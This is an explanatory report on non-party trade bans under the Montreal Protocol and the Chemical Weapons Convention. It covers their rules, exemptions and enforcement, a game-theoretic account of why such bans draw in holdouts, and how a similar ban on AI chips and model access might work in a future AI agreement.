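# Trade bans on non-parties: the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and proposals for AI

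## What do the two treaties control, and what would an AI version control?

A non-party trade ban is a treaty rule that forbids members to trade certain goods with countries that have not joined. Two treaties with nearly worldwide membership contain such rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 outlaws chemical weapons. Some writers on AI governance have proposed a similar ban for a future agreement that would limit the most capable AI systems. Members would stop selling advanced computer chips, and perhaps computing services and AI models, to governments that stayed out.

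A state that has bound itself to a treaty is a party, or member, and every other state is a non-party, or outsider. A state usually joins in two steps, first signing the treaty to signal its intent and then ratifying it to become bound. A state that joins after others have negotiated and signed the text can do so in one step, called accession.

### The Montreal Protocol

Ozone, a form of oxygen, collects in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, and absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could thin the ozone layer. More ultraviolet light at ground level causes more skin cancer and cataracts, weakens immune systems, and damages farming and ocean life, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), a record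 of the latest working-group talks under the Protocol.

The damage has nothing to do with where the gas escapes. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground. A molecule of CFC-12, an old refrigerant, lasts about a century, and winds spread it over both hemispheres within a few years. Some of it drifts up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom loose, and the chlorine attacks ozone in two steps:

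Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Industry and consumers in the northern hemisphere released most of the world's CFCs, but the deepest ozone loss occurred over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption because nobody can measure the gas leaking from every refrigerator. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which governments can calculate from factory and customs records. The original text covered some CFCs and the halons, a family of gases used in fire extinguishers. It set limits for developed countries and gave developing countries a grace period in which their use could still grow. In 1990 the parties added more CFCs and two industrial solvents, and created the Multilateral Fund, through which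 richer parties pay developing parties' extra costs of complying. In 1992 they added methyl bromide, a pesticide, and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as less harmful substitutes for CFCs.

HCFCs are due to disappear by 2030, apart from a small allowance that lets developing countries service existing cooling equipment until 2040. Their replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not harm ozone but warm the climate strongly. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 therefore brought HFCs under the Protocol and set schedules for reducing them. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Some gaps remain. Civil aircraft still carry halon 1301, and at the July 2026 talks Lesotho argued that nitrous oxide is the last ozone-depleting substance that the Protocol does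 not control.

The Protocol has 198 parties: every member of the United Nations, four other states and the European Union. It reached universal ratification on 16 September 2009. It and its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, were the first treaties in UN history to do so, according to the archived web page *Treaties and Decisions*.

Membership of the Protocol is universal, but not every party has accepted every control. An amendment that adds new chemicals binds only the parties that ratify it, so a long-standing party to the controls on CFCs can still be a non-party for HFCs. The Kigali Amendment, which covers HFCs, had 173 ratifications when the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in July 2026. By mid-November it had 176, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), leaving 22 parties outside, including Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Libya. Some of them are unlikely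 to ratify soon. The Protocol's technical panel had based a funding estimate on 19 developing countries joining soon, but conceded that this was optimistic when Japan questioned it.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Members promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

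A ban on chemical weapons is harder to draw than a ban on refrigerants, because many of the same chemicals have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and today manufacturers use it to make plastics. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one short chemical step. The Convention therefore defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas attack, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This definition covers even chemicals that are on none of the Convention's lists, such as chlorine, which may be used to treat water but not to fill a bomb.

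The three lists guide inspection and trade controls, and chemicals on any of them are called scheduled chemicals. Schedule 1 holds agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have little or no use outside war. Schedule 2 holds chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, collects yearly declarations from members and inspects military and industrial sites. It monitors civilian industry in many countries. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 members declared activities covered by the Convention for 2024, from China, Germany and the United States to Mauritius and El Salvador, and 11 more reported that they had none. Of the 90, 21 filed late. The Convention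 allows even Schedule 1 chemicals to be made in small amounts for research, medicine and protective work, such as testing gas masks, and 24 members expected to produce or handle them at declared facilities in 2026.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties on 15 August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025). Four countries were not parties: Israel, which signed on 13 January 1993 but has never ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have neither signed nor acceded. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a World Federation of United Nations Associations briefing for student delegates, lists the same four. All four are parties to the Montreal Protocol.

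### Free riding and relocation

Under both treaties, a government gives something up for a benefit that it shares with everyone else. This creates two problems that a trade ban is meant to solve.

One problem is free riding, which means enjoying what a treaty achieves without bearing its costs. Suppose ten countries each release 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, and nine of them sign a treaty and stop. World emissions fall from 1,000 tonnes to 100, and people in the tenth country get the same protection from skin cancer as everyone else, although its factories still use the cheap old refrigerant. Its government therefore has a reason not to join, and if the other nine governments reason the same way, there will be no treaty.

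The other problem is relocation, in which a restricted industry moves to countries outside the treaty. Suppose that refrigerator makers in the nine member countries close their plants, open new ones in the tenth and ship the refrigerators back. If this moves a third of the members' former CFC use to the tenth country, its emissions rise from 100 tonnes to 400. The members lose jobs and part of the benefit of their cuts, while the outsider gains an industry. Relocation adds to the outsider's pollution, which free riding only leaves in place, and it makes staying out more attractive with every country that joins.

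Each tonne of ozone-depleting chemicals adds to the harm, so nine countries out of ten still achieve most of what ten would, provided that production doesn't move to the tenth and cancel the gain. The Montreal Protocol can survive a small non-party with a few old factories. A state that keeps nerve gas while its neighbours destroy theirs, however, gains an advantage over them as well as a free share of the common benefit. The OPCW argues that the threat of use will last as long as chemical weapons may exist in any country. By that standard, the four states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention matter more than its membership of 193 out of a possible 197 suggests.

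### What an agreement on AI would restrict

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces in response to any input. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer repeatedly runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly. Training the most capable models, usually called frontier models, takes months and tens of thousands of AI chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. Inference is the use of the finished model to do work, from answering a question to completing a week of programming.

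Training a model and running it both need AI chips, but in very different amounts. Engineers commonly estimate that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses at each step and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Producing one token with the finished model takes about 2 × N. Training therefore takes about as much computation as generating 3 × D tokens, so a developer who trains on 20 trillion tokens uses as much as it would take to generate 60 trillion. This estimate is rough because it leaves out failed experiments and later rounds of training by trial and error, which add to the developer's computation, and the extra work of handling long documents, which adds to the user's. Still, it shows why someone who obtains finished weights avoids a very large amount of computation.

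A country that owns no AI chips can still use AI by renting chips or paying for model access. Cloud companies rent out chips in their data centres over the internet, and the customer decides what to run on them. That could be the customer's own model, one that its developer has published for anyone to download, or a stolen one. With model access, the customer sends requests to a model and receives only the output, while the weights stay with the developer. The developer can refuse some requests or close the account. A cloud company can also cut off a customer, but it may know much less about what the customer is doing.

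No treaty in force as of early December 2026 limits how capable an AI model a country may train or run. Proposals for one differ in what they would restrict. The natural candidates are large training runs, for instance through a cap on the total operations used to train one model, and large collections of AI chips outside inspected data centres. An agreement could also restrict publishing model weights, certain kinds of research, or the use of models above some level of ability. The purpose would be to keep any country from building or running systems that its neighbours, or its own government, could not control.

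Of the items on this list, chips most resemble a controlled chemical. They are physical goods that cross borders and, like phosgene, have many harmless uses. Weights do not behave like a chemical. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Scientists who suspect that someone is releasing a forbidden gas can sample the air, but copying a file leaves no trace there. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, are now looking into a mismatch between the emissions of one HFC that governments report and those that atmospheric measurements imply.

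This is why a single outsider could matter so much. Suppose the members of an AI agreement stop training more capable models, but a state outside it has copied the weights of the best one. A single server with eight recent AI chips can hold a model with a trillion weights, although serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once takes far more hardware. With enough chips, the outsider could use the model for cyberattacks or weapons research. It could also exceed the members' limit by training the model further or using it to design a successor. The members' restraint would make the copy more valuable, because it would stay level with the best models instead of falling behind within months, as a stolen model does in an open race.

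Relocation would also be a problem for an AI agreement. If members capped training runs at home, companies could move the work to data centres in a country without a cap, just as the refrigerator makers moved in the example above. They would not have to ship the product back, since users can reach a model from anywhere with an internet connection.

The AI case combines the civilian trade of the Montreal Protocol with the last-holdout problem of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A ban on selling chips, cloud services and model access to non-parties would try to use the loss of that trade to discourage holdouts. The loss might be more than enough to bring in a country that wants AI mainly for its hospitals and businesses. It is less clear whether it would bring in a government that already has a stolen frontier model, or expects to get one, and sees other countries' restraint as a chance to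 pull ahead.

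## What exactly may members not trade with outsiders?

A trade ban's effect on a government outside the treaty depends on which goods the ban covers, whether it stops members from buying, selling or both, and when it starts. The Montreal Protocol's ban covers all the chemicals that the treaty controls and some equipment that contains them, although the ban on HFCs starts only in 2033. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from supplying outsiders with chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2. Members may still sell them Schedule 3 chemicals, which have the largest civilian market, in return for a written assurance.

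### Chemicals under the Montreal Protocol

The ban is in Article 4 of the Protocol, "Control of trade with non-Parties". The original 1987 text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, had eight paragraphs. Later amendments added groups of chemicals, each with its own paragraphs and Latin labels such as "1 bis" and "2 ter". The current text, also published by the Secretariat, has 26 paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 required every member to ban imports from non-parties of the substances in Annex A, which lists the five main CFCs and three halons. The ban applied from 1 January 1990, a year after the Protocol took effect. A non-party with a CFC factory could still supply its own people and other non-parties, but it could no longer sell CFCs to any member.

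Paragraph 2 covers exports. The 1987 text required only developing-country parties to stop exporting controlled substances to non-parties, starting on 1 January 1993. The London Amendment of 1990 extended this ban to all parties, and it began in 1993, three years after the ban on imports from non-parties.

Even under the original text, selling to outsiders would have reduced the amount a developed country could use at home. Members normally subtract exports when they calculate the consumption that counts against their limit. Under Article 3(c), which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* gives in its 1987 wording, they could no longer subtract exports to non-parties from 1 January 1993. Suppose a member may consume 80 tonnes of CFCs a year. It makes 100 tonnes, sells 20 to a non-party and uses 80 at home. Until the end of 1992, its calculated consumption is 100 − 20 = 80 tonnes, which is within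 the limit. From 1993, it is 100 tonnes. The member has to cut production to 80 tonnes, and if it still exports 20, its own users get only 60.

If the customer joins the Protocol, the exporter can subtract the 20 tonnes again. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the rule was meant to give exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. Developing countries probably got an outright ban instead because they had no tight limit during their grace period, so the accounting rule would have had little effect on them. The rule remains in the current text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, although the general export ban leaves few exports for it to cover. An AI agreement that capped each member's total computing power could copy the rule by counting the chips that a member's companies sell to outsiders against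 that member's cap.

Developing countries that joined kept a legal supply. Developed members could produce up to 15 per cent more than their limits to meet the basic domestic needs of developing parties. The OECD explains that this extra production was meant to keep those countries supplied without encouraging them to build new factories.

For the chemicals added later, the import and export bans started together. Trade with outsiders in the Annex B substances (ten more CFCs and the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform) ended in August 1993. Trade in the hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs), a little-used group related to the halons, ended in June 1995, and trade in the HCFCs on 1 January 2004. In 1997 the parties agreed on an amendment that would ban such trade in the pesticide methyl bromide within a year of the amendment taking effect.

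### Products and technology

If the ban had covered only chemicals, outsiders could still have sold members refrigerators filled with CFCs. Paragraph 3 therefore required the parties to draw up a list of products containing Annex A substances and to stop importing them from non-parties. The parties adopted the list, Annex D, in Nairobi in June 1991. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex D*, it has six categories:

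- air-conditioning units for cars and trucks, whether or not they are already in a vehicle
- refrigerators, freezers, air conditioners, heat pumps and similar equipment for homes and businesses
- aerosol products, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which are partly reacted ingredients for plastic foam

The first category on the list made the ban broad, because it covered cars with CFC air conditioning. Personal and household belongings are exempt, so a family moving abroad could bring its refrigerator. The list has a column for customs codes, the numbers border officials use to identify goods, but the parties left it blank. The list took effect on 27 May 1992, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Adoption of Annex D* (1993), and each party that had not objected to it then had a year to impose the import ban.

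The product ban covers imports from outsiders but not exports to them. Paragraph 3 does not stop a member from selling an outsider a refrigerator containing CFCs, though from 1993 the member could not sell the gas to refill it. In 1997, African governments raised a related concern that imports of used refrigerators would keep their countries dependent on chemicals that the rest of the world was abandoning. The parties recommended regulating such trade but made no binding commitment.

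Paragraphs 3 bis and 3 ter called for similar lists of products containing Annex B substances and HBFCs, but the parties never drew them up. The OECD explains that by the time such a ban could have started, the chemicals were due to be phased out and the main producers had joined the Protocol, so the lists were not worth the cost and effort. Article 4 has no paragraph on products containing HCFCs, methyl bromide or HFCs. When the HFC trade ban begins, members will have to refuse cylinders of HFC gas from outsiders, but Article 4 will not require them to refuse air conditioners that contain the gas.

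The Protocol also addresses goods made with controlled substances but no longer containing any. This was a very large category in the 1980s, when electronics manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards and food companies used them for flash-freezing. Paragraph 4 gave the parties five years to determine whether a ban on importing such goods from outsiders was feasible.

The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts, studied the question in 1993. It found that a laboratory could detect traces of the chemical in some goods, but only at great expense. Other goods, including electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, had no traces left. The amount of CFC used to make each product was very small, and the panel concluded that the cost of detecting it greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The parties agreed at their meeting in Bangkok that year.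 The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* records their view that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and their request that the panel review the matter regularly. The OECD considered it unlikely that the parties would ever revive the idea.

This finding matters for AI because much of what a model produces carries no trace of its origin. Members could refuse to buy model access from a company in a non-party state, but they would find it much harder to refuse software, chip designs or drugs developed with that company's model. A program written by one AI model, for example, may look just like one written by another model or a person.

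The rules on technology are weaker than those on chemicals. Under the current paragraph 5, parties undertake "to the fullest practicable extent to discourage" exports to non-parties of technology for producing or using most controlled substances. Paragraph 6 bars governments from giving new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. A company building a CFC plant in a non-party state would have lost its government's export credits, the public loans and guarantees that often support such projects, but Article 4 did not forbid the sale. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recycling, containing or destroying the chemicals and for developing substitutes from both rules.

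### Who counts as an outsider

A country can avoid the trade ban without joining the treaty. Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, members may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and with Article 4, and if it has submitted data to prove this. The non-party must therefore cut its production and consumption as a member would and also refuse to trade with other non-parties. In the 1987 text, the exemption covered only members' imports from such a country, but it now covers their exports to it as well.

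Colombia used this exemption. It was not yet a party in 1992, but it had submitted its data and the parties found that it complied. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B*, the exemption ran from 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began, until the Protocol and the London Amendment took effect for Colombia. Paragraph 8 makes the ban easier to defend, because a country loses trade only if it stays out and also fails to restrain itself as members do. The drawback is that a country can keep its trade without ever committing to future restraint.

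A member that misses its targets is still a member, so the trade ban in Article 4 does not apply to it. The parties have other procedures for such cases. In 1997 they also adopted a narrow trade rule, under which a party still producing a chemical after its phase-out date may not export used or recycled stocks of it. At the same meeting they rejected a proposal to ban trade in controlled substances with parties that failed to set up import and export licences.

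Paragraph 9 extends the ban to cover trade with some of the Protocol's own members. It defines "State not party to this Protocol" to include, for any given chemical, a state that has not accepted the controls on that chemical. By late 1997, according to the OECD, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, 116 the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. Unless paragraph 8 exempted them, 47 members were therefore outsiders for the Annex B chemicals added in London and 91 for the HBFCs added in Copenhagen.

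Paragraph 8 could also protect governments that were slow to ratify. The Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions that applied it to Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan, and later to Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua. All were members of the Protocol, but the decisions concerned the Beijing Amendment of 1999, which introduced the trade ban on HCFCs.

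The parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an adjustment. Unlike an amendment, an adjustment binds every party six months after its adoption, so it creates no new outsiders.

### The ban on trade in HFCs

By 2014 every party had ratified the first four amendments, so Article 4's trade bans no longer applied to anyone. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* points out that the Kigali Amendment made the article relevant again. When that chapter was written, 50 parties had not ratified the amendment, compared with 22 now.

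The Kigali Amendment's limits on HFCs needed 20 ratifications and took effect on 1 January 2019, but its trade ban does not take effect until 1 January 2033. The ban needed 70 ratifications, and the amendment already has far more. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017), a notice to governments, quotes both clauses. Until 2033, Article 4 leaves members free to trade HFCs with parties that have not ratified the amendment. Besides the countries named earlier, allAfrica lists Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine as not having ratified.

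The Montreal Protocol's first import ban began a little over two years after the treaty was signed, but the ban on HFC trade with non-parties will begin more than sixteen years after the HFC amendment was adopted. The delay is partly due to the amendment's staggered limits. These began in 2019 for developed countries and in 2024 for most developing ones, and the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat expects them to begin in 2028 for the rest. The trade ban will start only after every group of countries has had limits for several years.

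### Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention's trade rules are in its Verification Annex, which has a separate part for each schedule. Part VI covers Schedule 1, which includes sarin and mustard gas. Its first paragraph allows members to transfer these chemicals only to other members. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter that Rautenbach and Kumar wrote as OPCW staff in about 2023, sets out the further conditions. The purpose must be research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, the total at any time may not exceed one tonne, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand. The only exception to this notice period is for tiny medical samples of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, which they may report at the time of transfer.

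Part VII covers Schedule 2, and its ban came in two stages. For the first three years after the Convention took effect, members could still sell these chemicals to outsiders if they obtained an end-use certificate under paragraph 32 from the government of the importing state. The certificate had to state that the chemicals would serve only permitted purposes and that nobody would transfer them again. It also had to give their types and quantities, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. On 29 April 2000 the full ban in paragraph 31 replaced this arrangement. Under that ban, Schedule 2 chemicals "shall only be transferred to or received from States Parties", according to the text published by the OPCW.

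Less than three weeks later, on 17 May 2000, the members exempted two kinds of goods from the ban: products that contain a Schedule 2 chemical below set concentrations, and consumer goods packaged for retail sale or individual use. A member may not ship drums of thiodiglycol to an outsider, for example, but it may ship bottles of ink that contain some if they are packaged for retail sale. A weapons maker would need an impractical number of these bottles to get enough of the chemical.

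A ban never replaced certificates for Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene. Paragraph 26 of Part VIII lets members sell these chemicals to non-parties if they take "the necessary measures" to ensure that the chemicals serve only permitted purposes. It also requires a certificate with the same five items. These requirements apply only to sales, so members may buy Schedule 3 chemicals from non-parties without a certificate, although they must declare the quantities each year, country by country.

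Paragraph 27 required the members to consider after five years, in 2002, whether to add further measures on Schedule 3 transfers to non-parties. They have not banned these transfers. At a 2013 review conference they restated the prohibitions on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 transfers to and from non-parties, and a decade later Rautenbach and Kumar still described Schedule 3 sales to non-parties as lawful.

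The Convention is strictest about the chemicals that an outsider's civilian economy needs least, and it lets members keep selling outsiders the bulk chemicals in Schedule 3. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, first banned trade in the most widely used chemicals it controlled. In 1987, goods and services worth $28 billion a year involved CFCs in the United States alone, according to a study quoted by the OECD. A ban on selling AI chips to outsiders would follow the Protocol's example. The Convention's treatment of goods with a large civilian market would instead suggest allowing sales to continue with certificates.

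The Convention also gives members some protection against each other's export controls. They may not maintain restrictions among themselves that would impede trade in chemicals for industry, farming, research, medicine or other peaceful purposes.

The Convention handles new chemicals more simply than the Protocol does. In 2019 its members added chemicals to Schedule 1 for the first time, and the transfer rules then applied to the new chemicals without members having to ratify the change. An AI agreement would have to update its list of restricted chips every year or two. If members had to ratify each update, as they do under the Protocol, some could be treated as outsiders for the newest chips until their parliaments acted.

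### Who checks

Members of both treaties write the bans into national law, and their customs and licensing officials enforce them. Under Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol, every party must license imports and exports of controlled substances, including used and recycled ones. It must also report its production and trade to the Ozone Secretariat each year under Article 7, listing trade with parties and non-parties separately. Smuggling has been a problem since the 1990s, when traders began passing off newly made CFCs as recycled. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed improving licensing and reporting and taking further action against illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on a decision and will take the matter up again next year.

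Unlike a customs office, the OPCW receives declarations from both sides of a sale between members. If one member declares an export of 50 tonnes and the buyer's government declares an import of 30, the OPCW can ask both to resolve the difference. Many mismatches have innocent causes, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, a mistake over units, or different rules for counting mixtures. When a member sells a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-party, the OPCW has only the exporter's figure, because non-parties file no declarations.

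OPCW inspectors can visit a member's plant sites that make more than 200 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals a year, with at least five days' notice. They have no such right in a non-party, where the exporting member relies on a certificate from the buyer's government about how the chemical will be used. Even among members, about a third had gaps in July 2023 in the laws they would need to collect data on transfers from their own traders. The OPCW (2024) counted 133 of 193 members whose laws fully covered the reporting of Schedule 1 transfers, 130 for Schedule 2 and 131 for Schedule 3.

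The rules of both treaties on trade with outsiders are as follows.

| Goods covered | Direction of trade | Start date | Exemptions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol** | | | | |
| Main CFCs and halons (Annex A) | Imports; exports | 1 January 1990; 1 January 1993 | Outsiders found to comply (paragraph 8) | National customs and licensing offices; yearly data to the Ozone Secretariat |
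| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform (Annex B) | Both | August 1993 | Same | Same |
| HBFCs | Both | June 1995 | Same | Same |
| HCFCs | Both | 1 January 2004 | Same | Same |
| Methyl bromide | Both | Within a year of the 1997 amendment taking effect | Same | Same |
| HFCs | Both | 1 January 2033 | Same | Same |
| Products containing Annex A substances (Annex D) | Imports only | Within a year of 27 May 1992 | Same; also medical aerosols and household belongings | National customs |
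| Products made with, but not containing, Annex A substances | None | Idea dropped in 1993 | Not applicable | Nobody |
| Technology and export finance | Exports discouraged; public finance refused | 1 January 1989 | Recycling, containment, destruction and substitutes | Each government |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | | | | |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Both | 29 April 1997 | None for outsiders | National authorities; notices and declarations to the OPCW |
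| Schedule 2 chemicals | Both | 29 April 2000; certificates for exports before then | Weak mixtures; retail goods | National authorities; declarations to the OPCW |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate; imports allowed | 29 April 1997 | Not applicable | Exporting government, relying on the importing state's certificate; declarations to the OPCW |

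## Why would a trade ban make a government join?

A trade ban counters free riding by adding a cost to staying out, which depends on how many other countries have joined. An outsider loses most of its trade if nearly every other country has joined, but if hardly any have, the members lose most of theirs and the ban becomes a reason not to join. Economists have developed this theory mainly for climate treaties, with the Montreal Protocol as their chief real example.

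### Why countries stay out when there is no ban

There is no world government to force a state to sign a treaty or keep to it. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), the economist Scott Barrett concludes that treaties must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that joining and complying must serve each member's own interest. He compares problems such as ozone depletion to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if they all cooperated.

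An invented example shows why countries may stay out of a treaty that would benefit them all. Suppose there are 21 equal countries. A country that joins the treaty cuts its pollution, which costs it 4 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all 21 join, each receives 21 and pays 4, for a net gain of 17. But each country benefits from the others' cuts whether it joins or not. Joining changes its own result by 1 − 4 = −3, so it stays out. The same is true for every other country, so none of them joins.

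The result is only slightly better if members can choose how much to cut. In the standard model of climate treaties, at most three countries join, according to Harstad (2024) in *On International Cooperation*. Hagen and Schneider (2017) derive the same limit in *Boon or Bane?* In the simplest version of their model, each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs q²/2. An outsider cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. Members take each other's benefits into account, so each member of a group of k cuts k units.

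In a group of four, therefore, each member cuts 4 units. If one leaves, it cuts only 1 unit, and the remaining three cut 3 each. Total cuts fall by 6 units, so the leaver loses 6 in benefits. But its own costs fall from 8 to 0.5, a saving of 7.5, so it is better off leaving. In a group of three, the loss and the saving are both 4, so a member gains nothing by leaving. In a world of 21 countries, three members and 18 outsiders would cut 27 units in total, while all 21 would cut 441 if they all joined the treaty.

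### How trade changes the decision

This version of the example with a fixed cost of 4 adds trade. Trade with each partner is worth 0.5 to a country, so a country that trades with all 20 others gains 10. The treaty bans trade between members and outsiders, so each country trades only within its own group.

Consider a country deciding whether to join when n of the 20 others are members. If it joins, it gets 1 − 4 from its own cuts and 0.5n from trade. If it stays out, it gets 0.5(20 − n) from trade. Joining is at least as good if

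1 − 4 + 0.5n ≥ 0.5(20 − n),

which gives n ≥ 13. This is the tipping point. The following table shows the country's result for different values of n, leaving out the benefit of the other countries' cuts, which it receives in either case. The last column adds a payment of 2 to each member.

| Members among the 20 others | Stay out | Join | Join with a payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −3 | −1 |
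| 5 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 13 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 0 | 7 | 9 |

With the ban, two outcomes are stable. If all the others are members, a government gets 7 by joining and nothing by staying out, so everyone stays in. If no others are members, it gets −3 by joining and 10 by staying out, so everyone stays out. The ban increases the first member's loss, compared with staying out, from 3 to 13.

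Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player wants to do what most of the others are doing. As Barrett points out, the decision to join can be a coordination game even though the underlying pollution problem is still a prisoner's dilemma.

A payment of 2 to each member lowers the tipping point from 13 to 11. If the 21 equal countries paid each other, the payments would cancel out, but under the Montreal Protocol richer parties pay developing ones through the Multilateral Fund. Barrett doubts that payments alone add much to what a treaty can enforce, since somebody then has to make the rich countries pay. He does see a use for them alongside trade bans, because threatening a ban may be unfair to countries that damage the environment but have little interest in protecting it, unless the treaty also covers their costs. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study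 of the Protocol, derives conditions under which payments and sanctions together can produce stable cooperation.

### Getting past the tipping point

A minimum participation rule, under which a treaty takes effect only once enough states have joined, protects the first countries to ratify. Suppose the treaty in the example, without any payments, takes effect only when 14 of the 21 countries have ratified it. Each country then faces one of three situations:

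- Fewer than 13 others ratify. The treaty does not take effect, so ratifying costs nothing.
- Exactly 13 others ratify. One more ratification brings the treaty into force, and the country that provides it gets 13 from the others' cuts, −3 from its own and 6.5 from trade, or 16.5 in total. Without the treaty it would get 10.
- More than 13 others ratify. The treaty applies in any case, and joining pays better than staying out.

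Ratifying never makes a country worse off, and it makes the country better off whenever at least 13 others ratify. All 21 countries therefore have good reason to join, and once they have, the ban no longer applies to any of them.

The best-known result of this kind is in Barrett's *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997). *Forging a global environmental agreement through trade sanctions on free riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2014) describes his model. The countries are identical, and each either pollutes or cuts its pollution. A small number of firms sell the same product in one another's markets. Barrett found that a trade ban with a minimum participation rule can sustain full cooperation, as long as the threat is credible. Eichner and Pethig also describe a later paper by Lui Chui Ying, which extended the model to countries that differ. In that version,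 sanctions could be credible but could not bring in every country.

A minimum participation rule is much less effective without a trade ban. In the example, a treaty without a ban could require all 21 countries to ratify. A country that refused would then lose 17, the net gain from full cooperation, if the others kept to the requirement. But the other 20 would each gain 16 by going ahead without it, so it could expect them to drop the requirement. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, also had a participation threshold and no trade ban. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) argues that the threshold did little to change what countries did.

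The Montreal Protocol had both. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it could take effect on 1 January 1989 at the earliest, if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the controlled substances. The members met these conditions by that date, according to a note on the treaty text by Qanoon, an Omani legal website.

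The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least eleven states had joined and its members accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the controlled substances. The consumption requirement matters more for the trade ban, because eleven countries that consumed little could not have threatened anyone with the loss of an important market. Because of the two-thirds rule, outsiders faced the loss of most of the world market, measured by 1986 consumption, when the ban on their exports to members began in 1990.

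A ban that works this way is hard to study because members never have to use it. Barrett wrote in 2008 that Montreal's trade restrictions had not been imposed and that the threat had been enough. This slightly overstates the case, because the ban was legally in force from 1990 and Colombia needed an exemption to keep its trade. A larger problem is that the ban would also have gone unused if countries had joined for other reasons, such as money or fear of skin cancer. Only the history of particular decisions, such as those of Korea, India and China, can distinguish between the two explanations.

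### Would members carry out the threat?

A ban hurts the countries that impose it as well as their target. Suppose 20 countries in the example have joined and one has not. The ban makes the outsider lose 10 and each member lose 0.5. If the outsider still refuses to join, the members could avoid their loss by quietly letting trade resume. An outsider that expects this has no reason to join.

Eichner and Pethig count a threat as credible only if no member would be worse off carrying it out than letting the outsider go unpunished. This test is strict because it ignores the value of a reputation for keeping promises. It also ignores domestic law, which might require customs officials to enforce the ban even when their government would rather not.

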